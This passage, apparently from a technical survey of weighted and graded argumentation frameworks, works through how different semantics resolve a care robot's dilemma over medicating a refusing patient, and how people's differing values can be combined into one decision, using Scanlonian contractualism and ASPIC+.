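Now suppose there are three arguments for withholding the medication: the refusal, the nausea and the waiting patient. Each attacks G with weight 3, and G attacks each of them with weight 7. Under grounded semantics, the robot can accept G only by ignoring all three attacks on it, which have a total weight of 9. To accept the other side, it need ignore only one of G's attacks, of weight 7, because the argument this frees defeats G and so reinstates the other two. The smallest budget that produces a decision is therefore 7, and the robot withholds the medication. With only two of the three arguments, the attacks on G would have a total weight of 6, and the robot would give the medication.

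So reasons can accrue, even when they should not. If a designer enters "the patient said no" and "the patient pushed the cup away" as separate arguments, one refusal counts twice.

The result also depends on the rule for defence, a technical choice that a hospital might never notice. Under Coste-Marquis and colleagues' rule, the three weak arguments defend themselves against G's attack of 7 with a combined 9, but G also defends itself against each attack of 3 with one of 7. Both sides are then preferred extensions. *A Novel Weighted Defence and Its Relaxation in Abstract Argumentation* (Bistarelli, Rossi and Santini, 2017) adds up the attacks in both directions. G's three attacks total 21 against 9, so the three weak arguments fail and only {G} remains. The same weights can therefore lead to withholding the medication, to a dilemma or to giving it.

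### Sum, maximum and minimum

Dunne and colleagues add the ignored weights together, so the budget limits the total amount of conflict. Coste-Marquis and colleagues allow other rules, such as taking the maximum. The budget then limits the weight of each attack the robot may ignore, but not the number of attacks. In the three-cycle, accepting any pair requires the same budget as before, but accepting all three arguments requires a budget of 4 instead of 7. With the three weak reasons, accepting G requires a budget of 3 instead of 9, so the robot gives the medication, and would do so however many such reasons there were.

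In return, the maximum needs less information. Coste-Marquis and colleagues point out that it requires only a ranking of the attacks, while a sum needs numbers whose sizes are meaningful. If the three weak attacks weigh 2 each instead of 3, the ranking is unchanged, but the sum falls from 9 to 6 and the verdict changes. Dunne and colleagues suggest that weights may simply rank attacks, in which case the absolute numbers are unimportant, but this is hard to reconcile with a budget that adds them up.

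The minimum makes little sense as a way to combine the weights of ignored attacks. Ignoring c's attack on a would use 4 of the budget, but also ignoring b's attack on c would reduce this to 1, and {a, c} would be an extension either way. The robot could therefore ignore a heavily weighted attack on a small budget by also ignoring a lightly weighted one. Coste-Marquis and colleagues' three conditions on a combining rule allow this, because none prevents the combined weight from falling when the robot ignores more attacks.

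The minimum works better on an inverted scale, where lower numbers mean stronger attacks. In *ConArg*, Bistarelli and Santini (2012) describe a general scheme in which weights can represent costs, fuzzy levels or probabilities, each with its own combining rule. Fuzzy levels run from 0 to 1 and combine by minimum. In Bistarelli, Rossi and Santini's version, 1 means no attack and 0 the strongest possible attack, so the minimum picks out the strongest attack, as the maximum does on an ordinary scale. Probabilities are multiplied. If each number is the chance that an attack fails, and the attacks are independent, then the chance that it was right to ignore two attacks at 0.5 is 0.25. On these inverted scales, the budget is a lower limit on the combined value rather than an upper limit.

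### Principles as assumptions, facts with weights

Baldi and colleagues combine a budget with assumption-based argumentation. Their assumptions are the ethical principles, and their weights belong to the facts. Slightly reworded, the rules for the care robot are:

- give ← risk, beneficence
- withhold ← refusal, autonomy
- contrary of autonomy ← give, refusal
- contrary of beneficence ← withhold, risk

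The risk of physical harm has a weight of 0.7. This weight represents the output of a fuzzy-logic system, which turns ratings such as the severity of an illness into a risk score. The refusal has a weight of 0.9 because the patient is very reluctant. The program works with whole numbers, so the weights become 7 and 9.

An attack weighs as much as the weakest fact in its derivation. To attack autonomy, the program derives "give" from the risk (7) and then uses the refusal (9), so the attack weighs 7. The attack on beneficence uses the same two facts in the opposite order and also weighs 7. With a budget of 0, there are two stable extensions, {beneficence} and {autonomy}. With a budget of 7, the program can ignore both attacks and accept both principles.

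The two attacks weigh the same, so they give no reason to prefer either principle. Baldi and colleagues instead compare the weights of the two actions, 7 for giving the medication and 9 for withholding it, and conclude that the robot should "slightly" prefer not to give it, though a human operator may overrule this. Both weights are inputs, so a program that compared them directly, without argumentation, would make the same recommendation.

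### Whether risk and refusal share a scale

The recommendation depends on 9 being more than 7, but the 7 measures likely physical harm and the 9 measures reluctance. Taking maximums and minimums doesn't require a common unit, but it does require a common order, and nothing in the example establishes that a reluctance of 9 outweighs a likely harm of 7.

The result is also sensitive to the assumed risk. Baldi and colleagues set it at 0.7 for a patient whose condition is 90% severe and whose mental capacity is 80% impaired. Earlier in the same paper, they report that the fuzzy system gives a patient with those two scores a risk of 95%. With that figure, risk would outweigh refusal and the robot would give the medication.

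Reluctance is probably also the wrong thing to measure. A calm refusal from someone who understands the consequences deserves at least as much respect as a frantic one from someone who does not. In this encoding, impaired capacity raises the risk score but does not weaken the refusal, whereas in the original graph the patient's lack of capacity was the objection to R.

Dunne and colleagues suggest several sources for weights, and some do provide a common scale. In an example with three competing diagnoses, two of the three symptoms behind diagnosis B are strongly present, compared with one of three for diagnosis A, so B attacks A with weight 2. This ratio is meaningful because both numbers measure fit with the symptoms. Health and autonomy have no shared measure from which to calculate such a ratio. Weights can also come from votes. If twelve nurses out of twenty think that the refusal should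 prevail, the weights could be 12 and 8. These share a unit, but they measure how many people hold each view, not how much is at stake. Dunne and colleagues also suggest measuring how far two arguments contradict each other, but "give" and "do not give" contradict each other completely, so both attacks would get the same weight.

A hospital could build a scale by asking clinicians how great a risk would justify overriding a given refusal. Each answer would set one level of risk equal in weight to one refusal. But the clinicians would then be weighing autonomy against beneficence in advance, which Baldi and colleagues wanted to avoid.

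### Accepting both principles

The extension at cost 7 contains both principles, from which the program derives "give" and "withhold", and no robot can do both. The rules do not state that the actions exclude each other, so once the program ignores the two attacks, nothing prevents it from deriving both actions. The designer could forbid any extension that yields both, but that would rule out the extension at cost 7.

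The cost may be more useful as a measure of how hard the dilemma is. Each attack weighs as much as the weaker fact, so the cost is the smaller of the risk and the refusal. If a patient firmly refuses a vitamin tablet and the risk is only 1, the cost is 1, which suits a case that is hardly a dilemma. Baldi and colleagues want to show a human operator how strong a violation each solution involves, and the cost is informative for that purpose even if nobody can carry out the solution.

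A real compromise would need another action. Baldi and colleagues introduce the scenario by asking whether the robot should try to persuade the patient, but their rules allow it only to give the medication or not. If the robot could explain the benefits and then accept the patient's answer, it might serve both principles without ignoring any attack.

### Why two attacks of 7 cost 7

The program ignores two attacks of weight 7. Their weights add up to 14, but Baldi and colleagues' implementation counts only the largest weight against the budget, so the result is 7. It would still be 7 if the program ignored ten such attacks. A user who sets a budget of 7 therefore allows the program to ignore any number of attacks of weight 7 or less, and might well think the budget limits their total weight.

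They chose the maximum partly because their inputs are fuzzy levels, and their general definition allows other rules. But a designer cannot simply replace the maximum with a sum, because the definition requires the rule for weighing a single attack to distribute over the rule for combining attacks, as multiplication distributes over addition. The minimum does not distribute over addition, because min(1, 1 + 1) is 1 but min(1, 1) + min(1, 1) is 2. To add the weights of attacks, the designer could multiply the levels of the facts within each attack instead of taking their minimum. Each attack would then weigh 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and ignoring both would require a budget of 1.26.

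### Weighting facts or weighting principles

Baldi and colleagues weight only the facts because, they argue, a principle creates a duty that circumstances may override, so the circumstances should decide how much the principle counts. This approach deals with a case that a value order handles badly. With the weight of the refusal fixed at 9, the robot withholds a vitamin tablet if the risk of going without it is 1 and gives insulin if the risk is 10.

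The alternative is to weight the assumptions, as *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) does. In its example, the weights represent how reliable sources of information are. In the care-robot encoding, the assumptions are the principles, so the same method would weight autonomy and beneficence themselves. If those were the only weights, the robot would again treat the vitamin tablet and the insulin alike.

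Using both kinds of weight makes the trade-off visible. Let v_b and v_a be the weights of beneficence and autonomy, and multiply each by the fact that engages it. The robot should then give the medication if

7 × v_b > 9 × v_a,

that is, if beneficence matters more than about 1.29 times as much as autonomy. Comparing 7 with 9 directly amounts to setting v_b equal to v_a. The principles therefore do have weights in Baldi and colleagues' recommendation, but they are equal and nobody has stated them. As they note, an earlier medical-ethics system called MedEthEx computed a weighted sum of this kind for each possible action.

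One weight per reason may still not be enough. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalises the philosopher Chris Tucker's theory that every reason has two weights. A reason's *justifying* weight helps to make an action permissible, and its *requiring* weight helps to make the alternatives impermissible. An action is permissible compared with another if the total justifying weight for it is at least the total requiring weight for the other. In Tucker's example, you can rescue a child from a fire only by suffering severe burns. The wish to avoid the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 0, while the reason to save the child has 100 of each. If these are the only options, you may stand by, because 500 exceeds 100, but you may also go in, because the requiring weight for avoiding the burns is 0.

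For the care robot, suppose the health benefit has a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 3, and the refusal has 9 and 5. Giving the medication is permissible because 7 is at least 5, and withholding it is permissible because 9 is at least 3. If we swap each reason's two weights, neither action is permissible, since 3 is less than 9 and 5 is less than 7. A nurse would want to know which case the robot faced, but Dung's framework represents both as a mutual attack between G and R.

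## Graded strength: scoring arguments instead of accepting or rejecting them

In the frameworks described so far, an extension either contains an argument or leaves it out. Graded frameworks give each argument a number, so an objection can weaken an argument without removing it. This suits the patient's refusal, which seems to keep some moral force even when the robot is right to override it. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit describe moral reasons in general this way in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*.

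### Base scores, supports and strengths

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework has four parts:

- a finite set of arguments
- a set of attacks
- a set of supports, which are directed links from one argument to another that it counts in favour of
- a function that gives each argument a base score, usually between 0 and 1

Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018) showed in *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* that the graded semantics they studied all calculate an argument's strength in two steps. An aggregation function combines the strengths of the argument's attackers and supporters into one number. An influence function then uses that number to raise or lower the argument's strength from its base score.

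For the care robot, let "give" and "do not give" each have a base score of 0.5, so that neither starts ahead. Baldi and colleagues assign a base score of 0.7 to the risk to the patient's health and 0.9 to the refusal. The risk supports "give" and attacks "do not give", and the refusal does the reverse. Nothing attacks or supports the risk or the refusal, so their strengths equal their base scores.

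### Four formulas

Below, w is an argument's base score, A is the total strength of its attackers, S is the total strength of its supporters, and E = S – A.

The **weighted h-categoriser** handles attacks only:

strength = w / (1 + A)

One attacker of strength 1 halves the score and two cut it to a third. No number of attackers can bring it to zero.

**DF-QuAD** comes from Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, who wanted to automate decision support for "wicked" problems. It multiplies where the other three formulas add. For each attacker, take 1 minus its strength, and multiply the results together. Do the same for the supporters. (With no attackers or no supporters, the product is 1.) Then:

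P = (product for attackers) – (product for supporters)

strength = w + (1 – w)P if P is positive, and w + wP otherwise

P always lies between –1 and 1, and its absolute value is the fraction of the distance to 1 or to 0 that the score moves. An argument with a single attacker of strength 1 and no supporters has a strength of 0.

The **Euler-based** semantics of Leila Amgoud and Jonathan Ben-Naim adds up strengths and puts the result in an exponent:

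strength = 1 – (1 – w²) / (1 + w·eᴱ)

However strong the attackers are, the strength never falls below w². An argument with a base score of 0.9 therefore keeps at least 0.81.

**Quadratic energy** also adds up strengths. Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, explains it as a balance of three forces: attackers push the strength towards 0, supporters push it towards 1, and a kind of gravity pulls it back to the base score. The balance is at:

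h = E² / (1 + E²)

strength = w + (1 – w)h if E is positive, and w – wh otherwise

Because E is squared, a small imbalance has very little effect. An E of 1 moves the score half of the available distance, but an E of 0.2 moves it only about 4%.

### One more reason

For "give", DF-QuAD's product for attackers is 1 – 0.9 = 0.1 and its product for supporters is 1 – 0.7 = 0.3. P is therefore –0.2, and the strength is 0.5 – 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. Under quadratic energy, E is 0.7 – 0.9 = –0.2, h is about 0.038, and the strength is about 0.48. Both results favour withholding the medication.

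Now suppose the patient's infection could spread to others on the ward. This is a second reason for giving the medication, with a base score of 0.4 and the same links as the risk. DF-QuAD's product for the supporters of "give" becomes 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so P is –0.08 and "give" rises only to 0.46. Under quadratic energy, E becomes 1.1 – 0.9 = 0.2, and "give" rises to 0.52.

| Semantics | "Give" / "do not give", risk only | "Give" / "do not give", risk and contagion |
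|---|---|---|
| Weighted h-categoriser | 0.26 / 0.29 | 0.26 / 0.24 |
| DF-QuAD | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.46 / 0.54 |
| Euler-based | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.47 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.48 |

The weighted h-categoriser ignores the supports, but this makes little difference here because every reason for one action also attacks the other.

The verdicts differ because the formulas combine reasons differently. Adding 0.7 and 0.4 gives 1.1, which exceeds 0.9. DF-QuAD in effect combines them into 1 – 0.18 = 0.82, which does not. The contagion argument would need a strength above 0.2 to change the decision under the other three formulas, but above 0.67 under DF-QuAD.

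DF-QuAD's 0.82 is also the probability that at least one of two independent events happens, if their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. This is a sensible way to combine the reports of two witnesses to the same fact, since the second adds little if the first was convincing. It is harder to justify for two separate harms, such as the patient deteriorating and others falling ill. The first harm does not make the second any smaller, so addition seems more appropriate. A hospital's graph may well contain both kinds of reason, but each formula combines all reasons in the same way.

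The result also depends on the actions' base scores. If the designer raises "do not give" to 0.6, as a presumption against acting without consent, withholding the medication again scores higher under quadratic energy, by 0.58 to 0.52.

### Quality, quantity or compensation

There are more extreme ways to accrue reasons. Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues, in *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks*, distinguish three policies for cases where one side has better reasons and the other has more of them:

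- *Quality precedence*: the side with the strongest single attacker does more damage. If a winner of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, asserts something and three students deny it, one would probably believe the medallist.
- *Cardinality precedence*: the side with more attackers does more damage, however weak they are. In a debate about the best YouTuber, for example, the number of followers may matter more than who they are.
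- *Compensation*: enough weak attackers can equal a strong one.

They prove that no semantics can satisfy more than one of these, and they give a formula for each. The quality formula divides the base score by 1 plus the strength of the strongest attacker. The cardinality formula divides it by 1 plus the number of attackers plus their average strength. With the contagion argument included, the quality formula gives 0.26 for "give" and 0.29 for "do not give", so the robot withholds the medication. The cardinality formula gives 0.17 and 0.14, so the robot gives the medication. It would do so even if the two reasons for giving had strengths of only 0.1.

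The choice of formula is therefore partly a moral one. Someone who thinks a clear refusal should yield only to a stronger reason has grounds to reject cardinality precedence, and someone who thinks modest harms add up has grounds to reject quality precedence. Neither view appears in the graph, so a clinician who inspected only the arguments and their scores would not see either one.

### Axioms for comparing semantics

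Researchers compare semantics by listing properties, or axioms, that a good one should have. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) use twelve in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*. All the semantics they compare satisfy the more basic axioms, such as *stability*, which requires an argument without attackers or supporters to keep its base score, and *directionality*, which requires influence to flow only along the arrows.

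*Neutrality* requires an argument of strength 0 to have no effect. Mossakowski and Neuhaus imagine a debate in which someone opposes a higher minimum wage because poverty is God's punishment for sinners. On a scale from 0 to 1, this argument can at worst have no effect, but if strengths can be negative, a sufficiently unacceptable attack can *strengthen* its target. Mossakowski and Neuhaus leave the choice of scale open because people's intuitions differ.

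Other axioms separate the semantics:

- *Weakening*: if the attackers outweigh the supporters, the strength falls below the base score. DF-QuAD fails this. With two attackers and one supporter, all of strength 1, both of its products are 0 and the score does not move.
- *Reinforcement*: a stronger attacker does more damage. DF-QuAD fails here too, because once one attacker has strength 1, the strengths of the others make no difference.
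- *Duality*: attacks and supports have mirror-image effects. The Euler-based semantics fails this.
- *Open-mindedness*: enough evidence can push any strength arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. The Euler-based semantics fails this because of its floor at w².

Quadratic energy satisfies all twelve. Alfano and colleagues list DF-QuAD as failing open-mindedness, but Potyka (2018) counts it as open-minded in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*. Attackers alone can drive a DF-QuAD score to 0, but a single supporter of strength 1 prevents any number of attackers from lowering the score.

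These properties matter when a fact should cancel a moral reason. Suppose a clinician establishes that the patient lacks capacity. This argument, C, has strength 1 and attacks the refusal. Dung's framework and value-based ones then reject the refusal. DF-QuAD gives the equivalent result, lowering its strength from 0.9 to 0. Under quadratic energy and the weighted h-categoriser it falls to 0.45, so an invalid refusal keeps half its strength. Under the Euler-based semantics it falls only to 0.86. That is still higher than the risk's 0.7, so the robot withholds the medication, and no further evidence of incapacity could change this because the refusal cannot fall below 0.81. A designer who uses one of the last three formulas should therefore remove an invalid refusal from the graph before scoring.

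A scoring method can satisfy every axiom and still give odd results. Alfano and colleagues consider an argument with a base score of 1 and two attackers of strength 1. Quadratic energy gives it a strength of 0.2. Adding 100 more attackers and 100 supporters, all of strength 1, leaves the result at 0.2, although the two sides are now almost evenly balanced. Alfano and colleagues correct this by also considering the size of the imbalance relative to the total strength of both sides. In one version, the argument's strength returns almost to 1. In the care robot example with the contagion argument, "give" still scores higher under the same correction, but the gap between the two actions shrinks from 0.04 to less than 0.001.

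### When the scores do not settle

If the graph has no cycles, a program can order the arguments so that each one comes after its attackers and supporters, then calculate every strength in a single pass. The graph in the worked example has no cycles because the reasons point to the actions and the actions do not attack each other.

In a cycle, an argument's strength depends indirectly on itself. The program starts from the base scores and recalculates every strength until the numbers stop changing, which may never happen. Suppose a designer represents the original dilemma as a mutual attack between G and R, gives both a base score of 1, and uses DF-QuAD. Each new strength is 1 minus the other argument's old strength, so both strengths alternate between 1 and 0 forever. With base scores of 0.9, they settle at about 0.47.

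Mossakowski and Neuhaus prove that no semantics that adds up strengths and meets their essential conditions converges on every graph. The Euler-based semantics always converges if no argument has more than four attackers and supporters in total, but Mossakowski and Neuhaus construct a graph with six per argument on which it does not. Quadratic energy can fail to converge with only two per argument. In Potyka's example, two arguments each attack themselves and support each other, and both DF-QuAD and quadratic energy end up alternating between two states.

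One remedy is to limit how far attackers and supporters can move a score. If the Euler-based influence function uses only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter, the scores settle on every graph. However, Potyka shows that no score can then move by more than 0.25, so no evidence can reverse the order of two actions that start more than 0.5 apart. Potyka finds the same trade-off in all the convergence guarantees then known for graphs with cycles.

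The other remedy is to update the strengths in smaller steps. In the mutual attack between G and R, if each strength moves only halfway towards its new value, both go from 1 to 0.5 and stay there. Potyka's continuous version makes the steps as small as possible, and the strengths then settle in the example where they do not under the ordinary versions of DF-QuAD and quadratic energy. Potyka had found no graph on which they fail to settle, but had no proof that they always do.

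Even a settled score may be arbitrary. In the mutual attack, any two strengths that add up to 1 satisfy DF-QuAD's equations, including 1 for G and 0 for R. G and R each get 0.5 because the starting point is symmetrical, so the scores give no more reason to choose between them than Dung's two preferred extensions did. Many researchers avoid these problems by excluding cycles, as *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (2026) does. A designer can usually do the same by linking reasons to actions but not linking actions to each other.

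### What a strength measures

Strengths are scores, not probabilities, so 0.48 for "give" does not mean a 48% chance that giving the medication is right. Under DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, the strengths of "give" and "do not give" add up to 1, but this follows from duality and the mirror-image links in the example. Under the weighted h-categoriser, they add up to only 0.56.

Strengths are also hard to compare across formulas. In an example from Alfano and colleagues, a claim about AI and employment with one strong attacker and two weak supporters gets 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.41 under the Euler-based semantics. (They also report 0.62 for a semantics modelled on neural networks, but their own formula for it gives 0.35.) A designer might tell the robot to act only on an argument with a strength above 0.55 and otherwise to call a nurse. In the original dilemma,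 "do not give" passes this test under DF-QuAD, with 0.60, but fails it under quadratic energy, with 0.52. The cut-off is therefore meaningful only for a particular formula.

Prakken argues in *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability* that anyone who proposes a graded semantics should state which aspect of strength it models. Prakken draws on Aristotle to distinguish three aspects: logical strength is how well an argument's premises support its conclusion, dialectical strength is how well the argument stands up to objections, and rhetorical strength is how well it persuades. The patient's refusal could score differently on each, since it may be a strong reason to hold back, but easy to challenge if the patient is confused and unpersuasive to a worried relative.

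The distinction also affects which axioms hold. *An abstract and structured account of dialectical argument strength* defines dialectical strength by the number of ways opponents could successfully attack an argument if the debate continued. Most axioms in the literature fail for this notion, so a semantics that satisfies every axiom may still be wrong for some purposes.

Base scores can also mean different things. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) allows them to represent either how credible an argument is or how important it is. The meanings that Amgoud and colleagues list include the certainty of the premises, users' votes, the trustworthiness of the source and the importance of the value that the argument promotes. Some of these can be measured. For example, Potyka suggests scoring an expert's argument by the share of the expert's past assessments that were correct,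 with a small adjustment for short records. This method can't score the importance of a value such as autonomy, because nobody can keep such a record for it.

The larger problem is that one number may have to represent both credibility and importance. A small chance of a fatal reaction and the near-certainty of mild nausea might both receive 0.3, for opposite reasons. If new tests then rule out the fatal reaction, the designer should lower the first score and leave the second alone, but the graph does not record why either score is 0.3. Splitting each argument into one for the factual claim and one for the moral weight of the outcome would help. The graded version of assumption-based argumentation in *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* makes this easier because each assumption can have its own score.

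### Trading one value for another

If a framework adds strengths together, enough minor conveniences can outweigh a firm refusal. Suppose the tablets expire tonight, the ward round is running late, the robot would have to make a second trip, and so on. Ten such reasons with a strength of 0.1 each total 1.0, which exceeds the refusal's 0.9. Many people would object that these reasons should not count against a refusal at all.

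With DF-QuAD, it takes 22 of these reasons instead of ten to lift "give" above "do not give". If the refusal has a strength of exactly 1, no number of weaker reasons is enough. This can make a value non-negotiable, but it fails when two such values conflict. If the risk to health also has a strength of 1, both actions score 0.5 and no other reason can break the tie. Quality precedence also prevents weaker reasons from outweighing the refusal, but it gives up accrual altogether, so serious harms no longer add up either.

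Thresholds are more selective. *Weighted Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (Brewka, Pührer and colleagues, 2018) lets the designer write a separate rule for each argument to calculate its value from those of the arguments linked to it. For the care robot, the rule for "give" could set its strength to 0 whenever the refusal is above 0.8, unless the danger to life is above 0.9, and use quadratic energy otherwise. The ten conveniences then cannot outweigh a firm refusal. If a clinician establishes incapacity, the refusal falls to 0.45 and the veto no longer applies.

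A strict limit on trade-offs makes the decision change abruptly at a boundary. If the robot estimates reluctance from the patient's voice, a change from 0.79 to 0.81 could reverse the decision. Mossakowski and Neuhaus treat continuity as essential in order to exclude cases where small differences in the base scores lead to very different strengths. A designer who wants a strict limit has to give up continuity at the boundary, but the robot could at least call a nurse when a score falls close to it.

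A designer could instead arrange the values in layers. The program scores each action separately for each value, compares the actions on the highest-ranked value, and moves to the next value only if there is a tie. This combines the value orders of Bench-Capon's frameworks with graded strengths, and it rules out trades completely. The trouble is that scores with several decimal places almost never tie exactly, so the lower layers would hardly ever matter. The obvious repair is to treat nearly equal scores as tied, which creates a new difficulty. Suppose autonomy ranks above health, differences of up to 0.06 count as ties, and the robot has three options:

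| Option | Autonomy | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the tablets by the bed | 0.80 | 0.3 |
| Remind the patient | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Press the patient to take them | 0.70 | 0.7 |

Reminding beats leaving, because they tie on autonomy and reminding is better for health. Pressing beats reminding for the same reason. But leaving beats pressing, because the gap in autonomy between them is 0.10, too large to count as a tie. The comparisons form a cycle, so there is no best option.

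The program could avoid the circle by first discarding every option that scores more than 0.06 below the best on autonomy, then choosing the healthiest of the rest. It would discard pressing and choose reminding. But under this rule, removing an option the robot would not have chosen can make it more coercive. If the bedside table is missing and the robot cannot leave the tablets, reminding becomes the best option on autonomy, pressing is within 0.06 of it, and the robot presses the patient.

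Where trade-offs are acceptable, someone still has to decide how much weight one value gets against another. Battaglia, Baroni and colleagues (2024) argue in *Integrating User Preferences into Gradual Bipolar Argumentation for Personalised Decision Support* that personalised decision support should take account of the user's preferences as well as general knowledge of the domain. For the care robot, the patient could decide in advance how serious a risk would justify overriding a refusal on a bad day. The base scores would then represent the patient's view of the trade-off instead of the designer's.

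## Decisions that affect people with different values

A decision by the care robot may affect the patient, a nurse, relatives and other patients on the ward. They may rank autonomy and beneficence differently, so a designer needs a way to get one decision from several sets of values.

### Accepting what everyone accepts

The most cautious method is to evaluate the framework once for each person and act only on arguments that all of them accept. It never compares how strongly two people feel, so it needs no common scale.

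This can work even when people rank values differently. Let N be the argument that the robot should withhold the medication because it causes nausea, and let N and G attack each other. The patient ranks autonomy first, beneficence second and non-maleficence third, while a relative ranks them in reverse. For the patient, R defeats G, which leaves N without a defeater. For the relative, N defeats G, which leaves R without a defeater. Both accept {R, N}, so the robot withholds the medication.

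Adding a nurse who ranks beneficence highest ends the agreement, because the nurse accepts only {G}. Each new person can only remove arguments from the common set, so large groups will often agree on nothing. Doing nothing then favours the people who wanted the robot to withhold the medication, as it does when the grounded extension is empty.

Adding an argument can sometimes restore agreement. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* offers heuristics for extending a framework to change an argument's status. In the original dilemma, without N, adding the finding of incapacity changes the status of G. But if people agree on all the facts and differ only in their values, there may be no such argument to add.

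Marcos-Vidal and colleagues think requiring unanimity is often too conservative for moral decisions. In their example, an autonomous vehicle must either run over a pedestrian or turn and scratch the car. The pedestrian has a very strong reason for turning and the car's owner has a weak reason against it, but there may be no action both accept. Unanimity also lets anyone block an argument by reporting a false ranking, though nobody can force the others to accept an argument.

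### Choosing which premises to consider

In Bench-Capon's frameworks, all audiences start from the same arguments but disagree about which attacks succeed. In *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+* (2024), Wallner, Wyner and Zurek instead have a person's values determine which premises they are willing to consider, and so which arguments they can build. This builds on earlier work by Zurek and Wyner (2022), who found the link between an argument and its value opaque in existing frameworks. They wanted to model motivated reasoning, in which people draw selectively on the same pool of information.

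The filter uses two functions:

- ValProp(i, v, p) is how strongly person i thinks that proposition p promotes or violates value v.
- ValLimit(i, v) is the lowest score on v that person i will tolerate.

Person i keeps proposition p only if ValProp(i, v, p) is at least ValLimit(i, v) for every value v. A score of "?" means that p has no bearing on the value, so it always passes. If an ordinary premise fails, the program replaces it with its negation. It also drops every defeasible rule that contains a failed proposition. Each person then has their own ASPIC+ theory with its own grounded extension, and the group accepts the arguments that appear in every extension.

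Suppose every limit is 2, and the patient and the nurse give these scores (the figures are invented):

| Proposition | Nurse: beneficence / autonomy | Patient: beneficence / autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The medication would help | 5 / ? | 3 / 1 |
| The patient refused | 1 / 3 | ? / 5 |

The nurse discards the refusal because it scores only 1 on beneficence, even though it scores 3 on autonomy. The patient discards the benefit because it scores 1 on autonomy. The nurse can therefore build only the argument for giving the medication, and the patient can build only the argument for withholding it, so they share no argument.

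The nurse's theory now also contains the premise that the patient did not refuse. This may describe motivated reasoning accurately, but it is the wishful thinking that Bench-Capon prevents by ranking facts above all values. A designer can avoid it by making the refusal an axiom. The nurse would then accept that the patient refused but still have no rule making the refusal a reason to hold back.

Filtering can also hide an agreement. If the patient considers only the refusal and a relative considers only the nausea, both conclude that the robot should withhold the medication, but from different arguments. The method identifies only shared arguments, so it misses this agreement. Comparing conclusions instead would detect it.

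The filter compares each person's scores only with that person's own limits, so people can use different scales. Doubling all of the nurse's scores and limits would not change the result. Wallner and colleagues present the framework as an account of how agreement and disagreement depend on people's values, and it seems better suited to explaining disputes than to settling them. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues describe a related model of negotiation, also by Wyner and Zurek, in which people can give up less important values to reach a shared set of propositions. This should produce more agreements, though it may reward people who exaggerate how much each value matters to them.

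### Comparing one person's reason with another's

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues use the same two functions but put everyone's reasons into a single ASPIC+ theory, where the reasons can defeat one another. They base this on the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's contractualism, a moral theory based on principles that no one could reasonably reject. Scanlon restricts the reasons people may use to reject a principle. A reason must be *personal*, meaning it concerns the interests of someone the action affects; *individual*, so people cannot appeal to total welfare; and *generic*, so anyone in a similar position could raise it.

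Each argument contains one person's reason, based on one value, for or against the action. A reason is included in the theory if its score on that value reaches the person's threshold, whatever its scores on other values. The score also becomes the strength of the argument's last rule, and a last-link comparison of these strengths determines which arguments succeed. Facts such as who owns a piece of information are axioms, which keeps factual disputes out of the moral comparison.

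In the worked example, a household robot knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette. It is now talking to another person, perhaps the smoker's partner, and has to decide whether to disclose this. All the limits are 2, and the information has these scores:

| Value | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

1. The smoker owns the information and is not the one receiving it, so the smoker has a privacy concern. The privacy score of 3 passes the limit. This gives an argument against disclosure with a strength of 3.
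2. The partner's privacy score of 1 fails, so the partner has no privacy argument.
3. The partner would receive the information and could use it to make better-informed choices. The autonomy score of 2 passes, which gives an argument for disclosure with a strength of 2.
4. The smoker's autonomy score also passes, but the rule about autonomy applies only to the person receiving the information, so it produces no argument.
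5. The two remaining arguments rebut each other. Since 3 is more than 2, the argument against disclosure defeats the other, and the robot keeps the secret.

If the smoker had consented to disclosure, another rule would have undercut the privacy argument regardless of its strength.

The strengths of different people's reasons are not added together. If five relatives each had an autonomy reason of strength 2, the smoker's reason of strength 3 would still defeat all of them. This follows from Scanlon's requirement that objections be individual. A designer who wants to combine people's reasons would have to use a different theory.

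When reasons must be personal, the nurse in the care robot's dilemma can no longer object on the patient's behalf that going without the medication will harm the patient's health. The reasons for giving and withholding the medication both belong to the patient, so the nurse's ranking of values does not matter. If the patient scores health at 3 and autonomy at 5, the robot withholds the medication. If the illness is contagious and a patient in the next bed scores their own health at 6, the robot gives it. If the others at risk are instead ten patients who each score their own health at 4, the robot withholds it.

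Unlike the filter, this method compares strengths between people. Only the order of the scores matters, so replacing every 3 with a 30 and every 2 with a 20 would not change the result. But if one person uses higher numbers than everyone else, that person's reasons will tend to win. The method assumes that a 3 from the smoker expresses a stronger reason than a 2 from the partner, but the framework does not establish this.

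Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could control which arguments win by misstating their preferences. The partner could claim an autonomy score of 4 and learn about the cigarette. The smoker could respond with a 5, and if both claim the maximum score, the arguments defeat each other and the grounded extension contains no verdict. The researchers expect that, in practice, designers will assign the weights or a system will infer them from context. That would make it harder for the people affected to cheat, but would also let the designer decide whose reasons count as stronger.

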